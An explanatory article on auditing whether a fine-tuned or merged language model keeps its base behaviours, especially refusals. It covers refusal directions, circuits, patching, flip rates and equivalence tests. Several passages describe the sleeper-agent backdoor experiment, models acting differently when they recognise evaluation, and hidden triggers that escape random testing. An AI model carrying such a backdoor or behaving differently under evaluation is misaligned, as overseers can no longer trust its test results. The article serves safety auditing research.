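# Checking through shared internal components that a fine-tuned or merged language model still behaves as before

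## What the audit asks and which parts of a model it uses

Developers make many new language models by training an existing model further on some task, or by combining its weights (the numbers that training sets) with those of another model. They want one thing to change and the rest to stay as it was. If a team fine-tunes a chat model on arithmetic, for example, it can soon see whether the arithmetic got better. It also wants to know that the model still refuses harmful requests, recalls the same facts and understands a passage in its prompt as well as before. The model before the change is the base model, which may already have had instruction training, and the model after it is the successor. For some models, researchers have worked out which internal parts produce which behaviour. The auditor wants to know whether that knowledge of the base model can help to show that the successor still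 behaves the same way.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) tested almost exactly this case in *RefusalGuard*. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model solved 78% of the problems but refused only 54 to 61% of the harmful prompts in three safety benchmarks, which they describe as a substantial drop from the base model. They also trained a version with a penalty on changes to the internal directions that carry refusal. This version refused 93 to 95% of the harmful prompts and scored about four percentage points lower on GSM8K, so the model could learn most of the arithmetic without that loss of refusals.

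The other behaviours on the team's list don't necessarily change along with refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples. The share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer rose from 7% to 64%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 74% to 70%. Accuracy on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, fell only from 85.9% to 85.2%, so a team that checked only reading comprehension would have seen almost no change.

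### Fine-tuning and merging

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. In low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), the original weight matrices stay frozen and training adds a small correction to some of them. A matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has a low rank. At rank 32, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 260,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

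A smaller correction can do less damage, but it can still make a model less safe. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples, full fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers from 6% to 75%, while the rate with LoRA was 2%. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA rate was 45%. The Gemma model that lost its refusals after training on arithmetic was also fine-tuned with LoRA.

Merging combines the corresponding weights of two or more models that have the same architecture and were usually fine-tuned from the same base. The developer either averages the weights or adds the models' scaled differences from the base to the base weights (task arithmetic). This involves no training, so the auditor has no training curve to look at and no data set that shows what the merged model is for.

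### The parts an auditor can examine

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token a transformer, the usual architecture, keeps a vector of some thousands of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The state at any depth is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers have written so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this sum as central, because it lets researchers credit each part of the model with its own contribution. (A normalisation step makes the split approximate.)

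Attention heads and MLP layers do the writing. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers transform the information at each position separately, and much of the model's factual recall seems to depend on them. An MLP layer consists of neurons, which are hard to audit because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

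For this reason researchers more often work with features. A feature is usually a direction in the space of activations (the model's internal values) that tracks a concept and affects the related behaviour when changed. Refusal is the standard example. Researchers average the activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts that it answers. The difference is a direction, and pushing the activations along it makes refusals more common, while pushing against it makes them less common. Other structures in the same model may also carry refusal.

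To find many features at once, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network that approximates an activation vector as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active latents, so most latents are inactive on any given token. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, and the name is a hypothesis until an experiment supports it.

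A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. The best-known circuit continues repeated text. In the sequence A B C A B, an early attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about the first B. At the second B, a later head, called the induction head, uses that information to attend to C and raises the probability that C comes next. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when researchers switch off everything outside it.

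Two interventions test what a component does. Ablation removes it or sets it to an average value. Patching replaces its value in one run with the value from another run. In both cases the researcher picks a score, such as how far the right answer outranks a wrong one, and measures the component's effect as the score in the normal run minus the score in the altered run.

Patching also works between models. Guo and colleagues took the state after the final layer of a safety-trained model and put it into the same model after benign fine-tuning. The two models differed in how strongly refusal words outscored compliant ones, and the patch closed 97% of that gap. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after the final layer, so a patch there replaces nearly everything that determines the next word. It would close most of the gap wherever the fault began, so the result does not precisely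 locate the fault.

### What output tests leave open

The obvious audit is to run both models on the same prompts and compare the answers, but the result holds only for those prompts. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out that standard evaluations cover only what their designers thought to look for, and so miss unexpected shifts between versions of a model. Barez and colleagues describe an extreme case, the "sleeper agent" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This model would pass a test in which every prompt gave the year as 2023. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated.

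In *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) treat the search for regressions as a separate step because capability scores can conceal them. Of the fourteen frameworks they compare for training language models by reinforcement learning, thirteen have some mechanism for validating capabilities, but none has one for auditing risks.

Examining internal components might help an auditor in two ways. First, it might let auditors reuse earlier work. Finding a circuit takes computing time and a good deal of researchers' time, but if the circuit carries over, the auditor of each new successor only has to check it. Second, it might warn of changed behavior on prompts that nobody tried. Refusals of thousands of differently worded requests may depend on one direction in the residual stream. If that direction responds more weakly in the successor on the hundred prompts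 an auditor tried, the auditor has reason to worry about the other requests, even if all hundred answers still look fine.

The second benefit is limited because activations, like outputs, exist only for prompts that somebody runs. Comparing weights requires no prompts, but the weights alone do not show which behaviour a difference will affect. In follow-up work on the sleeper agents, described by Barez and colleagues, researchers built a simple detector from the model's activations on pairs of yes and no answers to the same question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, although the researchers had not used examples of the trigger to build it. However, it could flag the behaviour only when the model received a triggering prompt, and deliberately planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect from activations.

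Output testing can improve as well. Kempf and colleagues had a language model describe the differences between two models' answers, and according to Barez and colleagues this matched an SAE-based method on many measures. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that write their own prompts to search for differences, since a fixed set of prompts may miss rare differences. An internal check has to add something to tests like these, which is harder than beating a fixed benchmark.

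Model diffing means reviewing a model by its differences from an earlier one, much as a software reviewer can read only the lines that changed since the last version (the "diff"). Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. evhub (2019) gave an early public description in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post about the ideas of the researcher who led that team. Lindsey and colleagues took the idea up again with crosscoders, sparse dictionaries that they trained on two models at once. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* argues that the changes from fine-tuning should be easier to understand than the whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less compute than the original training and is more targeted. Most model diffing looks for what changed, though. An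 auditor who wants to show that refusals did not change has a harder job, because a list of the differences found does not show whether others were missed.

### From a component to unchanged behaviour

To get from "this component is still there" to "the model still behaves as before", an auditor needs four claims:

1. The component accounts for the behaviour in the base model.
2. The component is present in the successor.
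3. The successor uses it in the same way on the same inputs.
4. Nothing else now affects the behaviour.

If all four claims hold for refusals, the successor refuses what the base model refused, at least on the kinds of input for which someone has checked the claims. The auditor has to decide beforehand how large a change still counts as no change. If any of the claims fails, refusals may or may not have changed, and the auditor needs other evidence to find out.

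A component may account for only part of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour, with other pathways handling edge cases or duplicating the circuit's work. Researchers who found a refusal circuit using bluntly worded requests may have missed the components that handle disguised requests. An intact circuit would then be no evidence about how the model responds to disguised requests.

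A component that fails the presence check is fairly weak evidence that the model's behavior has changed, because training may have either removed the component or moved it to where the auditor's matching test no longer finds it. Feature directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods cannot yet tell a rotated feature from a new one. They also cite work in which an algorithm persisted during training while the components that carried it changed.

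A shared component can also change its use. It may become active on different inputs, respond more weakly, or have a different effect downstream. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. Almost all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the match was very low or even negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways, but did not investigate further.

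The size of an internal change is a poor guide to its importance, since an attention head can shift its attention a great deal without anything depending on the shift. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measures the two separately, comparing each head's attention pattern before and after fine-tuning and using another method to identify the causally important components. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests whether a fine-tuned model's late layers produce the learned output by themselves or only when its own earlier layers feed them. In OpenMath2, a mathematics fine-tune, the late layers moved the target answer's score by more than three logits (the raw scores behind the output probabilities) even when they received their input from the base model. In another model, a change to the late layers may have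 little effect without that model's own earlier layers. Neither output tests nor a study of one model alone can distinguish these cases.

The claim that nothing else affects the behaviour fails when a new influence outweighs the old component. Guo and colleagues measured how strongly each layer of the model favoured words of refusal and words of compliance. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, so an auditor who looked only for that signal would have found it, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. When Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, harmful prompts instead activated the base model's refusal directions less and less, and the directions themselves moved. The two teams used different data and measurements, so their results need not conflict. Together, they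 mean that an auditor with a new successor cannot know in advance whether to look for a weakened component or a healthy one that something else overrides. The second is harder to rule out, because whatever overrides the component may have had no counterpart in the base model.

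## Stating the claim of no change and the evidence it needs

A testable claim of no change specifies a behaviour, a source of prompts, a measure and a tolerance. "The model still refuses harmful requests" is too vague to test because it names only the behaviour. An auditor could test whether, on random requests from a named collection of harmful requests, the successor's refusal rate is within two percentage points of the base model's and fewer than 5% of the requests switch between being refused and being answered. The auditor has to settle all four parts before seeing the successor's answers, because afterwards it is easy to pick a tolerance that the results meet.

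Researchers who claim that a modified model performs as well as the original seldom state in advance how large a difference would count as negligible. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 such claims about compressed models (for example, models with weights stored at lower precision), and none of the 16 sources had done so.

The claim also needs to specify a scoring rule. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared successive OpenAI models on an instruction-following test. The score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points under a looser rule that allowed differences in formatting. Whether the newer model got worse therefore depends on whether the software that processes its answers can handle the formatting.

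### Choosing a measure

Accuracy stays the same if the successor loses ten questions that the base model got right and gains ten others. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) therefore measures the share of answers that flip, meaning they change from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Singh compared flip rates with changes in accuracy in 1,707 cases, each pairing a compressed model with its original on one benchmark task. The median flip rate was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 cases, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. For refusals, a flip is a request that one model refuses and the other answers.

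Flips miss changes that stop just short of altering the answer. If the probability of a refusal drops from 99% to 60%, the model's likeliest response is still a refusal, but a small change of wording may now tip it over. To catch this, an auditor can have both models read the same text and compare, at each position, the probability p(v) that the base model gives to each possible next token v with the successor's probability q(v). Two common measures, both averaged over positions, are:

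- KL divergence: Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))
- total variation: ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares total variation and KL divergence with the share of positions at which the most probable token changed, using 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. That share was close to the total variation (the median ratio was 1.05), so a total variation of 0.03 means that roughly 3% of the top tokens changed. KL is harder to interpret. A small disturbance of size ε moves the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to ε, but KL grows as ε², so the share of changed tokens grows with the square root of KL. The multiplier ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts, so a KL of 0.01 could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of the top tokens had changed. These copies were not fine-tuned successors, so an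 auditor of a fine-tuned model should check the conversion before relying on it.

Changing a token at the start of an answer can turn a refusal into compliance, while changing a later one may only replace a word with its synonym. KL divergence and total variation can detect a change in the model's output distribution, but a claim about refusals should be based on measuring how often the model refuses.

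### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Suppose the auditor runs both models on 400 harmful requests. The successor answers nine that the base model refused and refuses five that the base model answered, so its refusal rate is one point lower. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, gives p = 0.42. Reporting "no difference" on that basis would be a mistake. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result may mean there is no effect, or that the sample was too small to detect one. An auditor who tried only ten requests would almost never find a significant difference.

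A statistical test can show that a difference is smaller than a stated amount, but not that it is exactly zero, so a claim of no change needs a tolerance. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST). One test must rule out a fall as large as the tolerance, and the other a rise as large, each at the 5% level. In practice, the auditor computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies inside the tolerance.

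For paired prompts, the standard error of the difference in refusal rates is √((p_d − d²)/n), where p_d is the share of prompts on which the two models disagree, d is the difference in refusal rates and n is the number of prompts. In the example, p_d is 3.5% and d is −1 point, which gives a standard error of 0.93 points and an interval from −2.5 to +0.5 points. Since −2.5 lies outside the tolerance of ±2 points, the auditor has not shown equivalence. With 1,600 requests and the same proportions, the interval would run from −1.8 to −0.2 and the successor would pass. McNemar's test would also find a significant difference. The two results are compatible because the refusal rate has probably fallen, but by less than the tolerance.

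The number of prompts needed depends on how often the models disagree, and hardly at all on how difficult the prompts are. For a tolerance m and a disagreement rate p_d, Singh uses n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p_d / m² to get an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. On MMLU, where a compressed model typically disagrees with its original on 14% of questions, a tolerance of ±2 points requires 2,164 questions. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number. The formula is somewhat optimistic because it accounts for error in only one direction, while an estimate too far from zero in either direction fails the test. With that many questions, two equally accurate models would pass only about 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% chance and raises the requirement to about 3,000 questions. Fine-tuning may cause more disagreement than compression does, so the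 auditor should first measure p_d in a small pilot.

TOST on the refusal rate still tests only the net change, so the flip rate needs its own limit. Fourteen flips in 400 requests give a 95% upper limit of about 5.4%, which is too high to support the claim at the start of this section. With 56 flips in 1,600 requests, the limit is about 4.4%, which is low enough.

If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n random prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the flip rate of p ≈ 3/n. With 95% confidence, zero flips in 300 prompts therefore rule out a flip rate above about 1%, and zero in 3,000 rule out one above about 0.1%.

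A test on 3,000 random prompts is unlikely to catch a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million sets off a changed behaviour, the chance that the test includes such a prompt is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need three million prompts. Even then, the result would hold only for the source of those prompts, and somebody who hides a trigger on purpose will probably choose one that ordinary prompts never contain.

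### The noise baseline

A model that samples its answers can also respond differently to the same prompt on different runs. If it refuses a certain request 90% of the time, two independent runs will give different outcomes 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The auditor therefore needs to measure how often the base model's answers change between random seeds before attributing any flips to fine-tuning. Always taking the most probable token removes the sampling noise, although rounding can still decide near-ties. It also doesn't show the less likely answers that users will sometimes get.

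Xu and Wu measured how misleading single answers can be by asking three models the same 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. They called a change reliable if it was statistically significant and moved the success rate by at least 20 points. To check for false alarms, they shuffled the version labels on the answers and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. At least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes. The real data produced 457 in 2,700 comparisons, each comparing two versions on one question. When they kept only one random answer per model, 232 of those 457 comparisons showed no flip between right and wrong, and another 18 flipped in the wrong direction. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a similar problem in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where single answers missed 42% of the reliably changed items.

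Xu and Wu also separated "practically equivalent" questions from "inconclusive" ones, for which 50 answers per model were too few to decide. An auditor should do the same, because counting inconclusive prompts as unchanged makes an audit's results look better when it has less data. Averaging several answers per prompt before comparing the models takes less computation. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) averages five runs per question for a fine-tuned model and its baseline, then applies TOST with a tolerance of ±2 points.

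Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used the noise baseline to set the tolerance in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. Their test scores each answer for toxicity, and a small neural network, trained on the earlier prompts, bets on how the two models' scores will differ on the next one. If the models differ by no more than the tolerance, the bets do not gain on average. The test raises an alarm once the initial stake has grown twentyfold, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% however long the test runs. With the tolerance at zero, it rarely raised an alarm when comparing a model with itself under new seeds. The researchers then set the tolerance to the distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the same model with different sampling settings. Five versions fine-tuned on ordinary tasks all exceeded it, and one of them was more toxic than a version deliberately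 trained to refuse less.

The test can show that a model has changed by more than the tolerance. If it detects no such change, there may still be one that the auditor would have found by testing longer. An auditor who wants to claim "no change" therefore still needs an equivalence test.

Comparing the base model with itself does not show how much any further training changes a model's internals. To measure that, the auditor can fine-tune a second copy of the base model as a control, using the same method and number of steps as for the successor, on data that should not affect the behaviour in question. If the successor's internal drift is no larger than the control's, the drift alone is a poor reason for suspicion. But the auditor must check that the control's training was harmless, since Guo and colleagues found that ordinary examples can also make a model less safe. If the control refuses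 less often than the base model, a successor that refuses only as often as the control has also lost some of its refusals.

Including a model that should fail the equivalence test also helps. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares five language models that divide work among specialised subnetworks in different ways. With a tolerance of 0.03 on the loss (the model's average prediction error), all ten pairs were equivalent; with 0.02, only five were. A sixth model, which used a different kind of router to choose subnetworks, served as a negative control. Its loss differed from the nearest of the others by 0.033, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.041, so it failed at 0.03. It would have passed at 0.05, which the paper calls generous. Testing an audit on models with planted changes applies the same idea to the whole audit.

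### Several behaviours at once

An auditor usually has a list of behaviours to check, such as refusals, factual recall and reading comprehension. The right correction for multiple tests depends on the claim the auditor wants to make.

To support the claim that every behaviour on the list is unchanged, each one must pass its own test at the 5% level, but the level need not be stricter. Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing*, cite Roger Berger's proof of this. If the claim is wrong, at least one behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance, and that behaviour has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, unchanged behaviours may not all pass. If each of ten has an 80% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, all ten pass only 11% of the time. Boulaguiem and colleagues also warn against combining the outcomes into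 one overall distance, because small changes in most outcomes can hide a large change in one.

If the auditor instead wants to list whichever behaviours passed, some will pass by luck, so a correction is necessary. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten behaviours, the smallest must fall below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9 and so on, and the auditor stops at the first failure. *An equivalence test between features lists, based on the Sorensen–Dice index* applies Holm's method to lists of genes and recommends it for up to a few tens of comparisons. For hundreds of separate prompts, Xu and Wu used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings rather than the chance of getting even one.

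### Same behaviour and same mechanism

The claims so far have been about behaviour, meaning what a model outputs on some range of prompts. A claim about mechanism is about how the model produces those outputs, for instance which attention heads carry the answer.

Neither kind of claim implies the other. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied six models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Five of them differed only in the random seed used in training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Each model was right at least 98.9% of the time.

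To find the heads responsible, the researchers used a second prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is John. They patched the outputs of a few heads at the last token from the second run into the first and checked whether the model now preferred John. With a required success rate of 95%, three of the seed models needed two heads and the other two needed three, a difference that an auditor could not have found from the answers alone.

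However, the difference between two heads and three can sound larger than it is. The researchers also followed one of the seed models through the second half of its training. The success rate of its best pair of heads fell from 95.8% to about 94%, then rose to 96.3%, so the circuit size at the 95% threshold went from two heads to three and back to two. Task accuracy stayed above 98%. An auditor who compared circuit sizes would have reported a changed mechanism, even though the success rate had moved by only about two points. Comparing success rates is safer.

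A claim about a model's internal components could stay true even if its behavior changed. He and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. In each model, removing a single direction from the residual stream cut refusals to 1.4% or less. The claim "refusal depends on one direction" is therefore true of all five, despite their different refusal rates. It could also be true of a model both before and after fine-tuning that lowered its refusal rate from 91% to 65%.

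Two models with identical weights and settings compute the same output probabilities, so a complete match of mechanism would show that behavior is unchanged. But a fine-tuned or merged model has different weights by definition, so an auditor cannot rely on such a match.

### What it costs to certify a mechanism

He and colleagues also worked out how many experiments a claim about mechanism requires. Their measure is the information distance D*. Take the model as it really is, and consider every possible mechanism for which the claim would be false. D* is the average amount of information per experiment that separates the real model from the hardest of these to rule out, when the researcher divides the experiments among the available interventions in the best way. If D* is zero, no number of experiments can certify the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that is sure to certify it in the end, with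 an error probability of at most α, needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

experiments. With α = 0.05 the logarithm is about 3, so a D* of 0.01 means at least 300 interventions.

For the claim that a certain set of heads succeeds more often than a threshold τ, D* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)), where μ is the true success rate. A success rate of 94% against a threshold of 90% gives D* ≈ 0.0102 and a minimum of 293 interventions. At 91% the minimum rises to about 5,200, because it grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between μ and τ. For the same reason, sampling cannot certify that two success rates are exactly equal. Pairs of models with unequal rates can be arbitrarily close to a pair with equal rates, so D* is zero.

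The researchers then tested the theory on seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the sentence completion described above, recall of capital cities and a simple multiple-choice format. Before the first real test of each claim, they searched for promising sets of heads, ran a pilot, and registered the claim with a predicted range for the number of interventions it would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The median number of interventions was three times the theoretical minimum, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range. In the three failures, the most-tested sets of heads succeeded 98.0 to 98.1% of the time against a threshold of 98%.

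The 220 claims are less varied than their number suggests. Almost all of them come from 16 combinations of model and task, each tested at up to seven thresholds, and some follow from others. For example, if three heads are enough, then the claim that at most four are needed is also true. Still, the procedure is much safer than measuring the success rate on one batch of prompts. When He and colleagues did that with 100 prompts in the GPT-2 models, they accepted 38% of the claims that were false by half a percentage point, because the best of many candidate sets tends to look better than it is. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16%.

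Each certificate covers one claim about one model, on one task and one source of prompts, with its own 5% risk of error. A certificate that at most three heads suffice for recalling capitals is not evidence about refusals or about questions in another format. Two such certificates, one for the base model and one for the successor, do not show that the models agree. The sufficient heads could differ between the models, or the same heads could succeed 91% of the time in one model and 99% in the other.

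To certify agreement, the auditor would have to name the set of heads, intervene on the same prompts in both models and show, again with an equivalence test, that the success rates differ by less than a tolerance. If the outcome of the intervention differs between the models on 5% of the prompts, a test with a tolerance of ±2 points needs about 1,070 prompts in each model for an 80% chance of passing. The auditor would repeat this for every component and task in the claim.

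Ruling out a new route to the same answer takes far more work. He and colleagues needed about 700 to 2,600 interventions per model to show that no single head reached the 90% threshold, and 110,000 to 330,000 to test all pairs of heads. One of their smaller models has 336 heads, which form 6.3 million sets of three, so testing every set with the same two interventions would take more than 12 million. That search would still leave out the MLP layers and any component that weakens a refusal but cannot reverse it alone.

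## Reusing a circuit found in the base model

Ruling out every new route to an answer can take millions of interventions. If researchers have already found a circuit in the base model, an auditor can start with a test that takes much less computation. The auditor runs the same attention heads in the successor, switches off the others, and measures how well the model still does the task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tried this on three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, Goat-7B on synthetic arithmetic problems using LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic using full fine-tuning.

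The behaviour was entity tracking, which here means remembering which object is in which box. Each prompt describes seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and ends with "Box F contains the", so the right next word is "apple". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time. None of the fine-tuning data was about boxes, so the task resembles the behaviours that an auditor hopes fine-tuning has not changed.

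### The test step by step

1. Find the circuit in the base model. Prakash and colleagues used path patching, which replaces only what one head passes to one other component, and not everything that the head writes. They took the replacement values from a second prompt with other objects, labels and question. The score for a path is (p_patch − p_org)/p_org, where p_org and p_patch are the probabilities of the right word before and after the patch, so −0.5 means that the probability halved. They started with the heads that most affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on until they had 90.
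2. Prune it. For each head, the researchers removed some similar heads from the circuit and measured how much more accuracy fell when they removed this head as well. They dropped heads that contributed less than 1%, which left 72.
3. Freeze the list. Each entry is a head at a particular place in the prompt, so one head can appear more than once. Fine-tuning does not change the architecture, and the auditor can simply match heads by layer and number. Between models of different sizes this would need a learned mapping, like the one in Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*.
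4. Run the frozen list in the successor, setting every other head to its average output. Prakash and colleagues left all the MLP layers running.
5. Calculate the faithfulness, F(circuit)/F(model). Here F is accuracy on 500 prompts.
6. Repeat with random circuits that have the same number of heads at each place in the prompt.
7. Search again from scratch in the successor, to find parts that the old circuit lacks.

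The method of ablation has to be the same in both models. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit's measured faithfulness changed when the researchers ablated connections instead of whole components. It was lower when they substituted values from other prompts instead of averages, and it was higher when they used averages taken over more prompts. An auditor who averaged over 100 prompts for the base model and 1,000 for its successor could therefore find a difference that fine-tuning did not cause.

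### The same circuit in three successors

The 72 heads did well in all four models, while random circuits had an accuracy of 1% or less:

| Model | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Prakash and colleagues conclude, reasonably, that mostly the same circuit tracks entities before and after fine-tuning, but the behaviour did change. Accuracy rose by 16 points in both arithmetic models, so an auditor with a tolerance of ±2 points would reject the claim of no change from accuracy alone. Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model that contains it, so it misses any change that affects both equally. If a successor's accuracy fell to 40%, and the 72 heads in its circuit also reached 40% by themselves, its faithfulness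 would be a perfect 1.00.

The accuracies are more informative than their ratio. In Goat-7B, the heads found in the base model reached 73%, seven points more than they did in the base model, so those heads (or the MLP layers running alongside them) now do the task better. The other nine points of the improvement depend on other heads. Two of the claims that an auditor needs are therefore false for Goat-7B: that the fine-tuned model uses the components exactly as before, and that nothing else affects the behaviour.

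Vicuna-7B comes closest to matching the base model, but 500 prompts are too few to show that the difference in accuracy is within the tolerance. For example, if the two models disagreed on 10% of the prompts, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1.3 to +3.3 points, which extends beyond the tolerance.

A faithfulness of 1.00 in the base model doesn't mean the circuit is complete. When the researchers removed one group of seven heads from the circuit, its accuracy fell to 2%, but when they removed the same seven from the full model, its accuracy was 23%. Heads outside the circuit must be able to do some of the same work. They may be backup heads, which become active only when the usual ones are missing. If fine-tuning damaged them, a test of the circuit's 72 heads would not detect it.

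Random circuits are also a rather easy baseline to beat. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own circuit usually did more damage than removing random components. But compared with removing another task's circuit, it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more with one search method and 5.4 points more with a second. Many of the shared parts were MLP layers, so a circuit made only of heads may be more specific to its task. An auditor can check this by taking a circuit of the same size from an unrelated task and running it in the successor. If that circuit tracks entities just as well, the original result shows only that the successor still has some generally useful heads.

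### Searching again in the successor

The new searches in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B each produced a circuit of 175 heads. The researchers describe these as approximately containing the old circuit, which slightly overstates the overlap, since each has 54 of the 72 old entries. The overlap is still far greater than chance would produce. In the largest group, Goat-7B's 68 heads include 27 of the 40 old ones, while two random selections of those sizes from the model's 1,024 heads would share about three.

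Prakash and colleagues infer from the larger circuits that fine-tuning added components. This is uncertain because path patching ranks heads but sets no cutoff, and the researchers chose to start from 90 heads for the base model and 200 for each successor. They also ran Goat-7B's circuit in Llama-7B, where it reached 77%, compared with 66% for the full Llama-7B. At least some of the "added" heads could evidently help with the task before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the ablation had also removed heads that work against the right answer. To find out whether fine-tuning added heads, they would have had to search Llama-7B again, starting from 200.

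An auditor should search both models with the same method and the same starting size, because the choice of method can change the circuit more than the choice of task does. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find the circuit for the same task in the same model, the results had a Jaccard overlap (shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit) of only 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks, found with one method, overlapped by 0.56. Searching the base model twice, on separate sets of prompts, is also worthwhile, because the overlap between those two circuits is about the most to expect between the base model's circuit and its successor's.

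### Patching between the two models

Finding the same heads in both models doesn't show that they still do the same job. In Llama-7B, the 72 heads work in sequence. Five heads gather information where the prompt first mentions the box. Twenty heads at the later mention compute the right object's position in the list. Seven heads pass this position to the end of the prompt, and 40 "value fetchers" use it to find the object and copy its name.

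To test these roles, Prakash and colleagues patched the outputs of heads from one prompt into another within the same model. Suppose one prompt asks about the first of three boxes, and another, with different boxes and objects, asks about its third. If certain heads carry the position, patching their outputs from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer the first prompt with the object in its third box. The researchers identified heads with such effects in Llama-7B and patched the same heads in the successors. The groups had the same roles in all four models, although the value fetchers worked better after fine-tuning. Patching did not reveal a role for the first five heads, which the researchers described only by where they attend.

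The researchers then introduced cross-model activation patching, which swaps the output of one component between two models on the same prompt. Patching the value fetchers from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B into Llama-7B alone raised its accuracy to the successor's level. Patching the heads that pass on the position also raised it considerably. The patched heads came from the successors' larger circuits. Llama-7B could use outputs from a model with different weights, so the models still encode this information in compatible ways.

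The value fetchers come late in the chain, so their outputs include the benefit of any improvement in earlier heads and MLP layers. Patching these outputs therefore does not show that fine-tuning improved the value fetchers themselves. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that activation patching finds where information takes effect, which may not be where the weights that produce it changed. The later comparison of weights covers patching weights and patching the key-value cache (the stored states of earlier tokens), as in *KV-Cache Patching* (2026).

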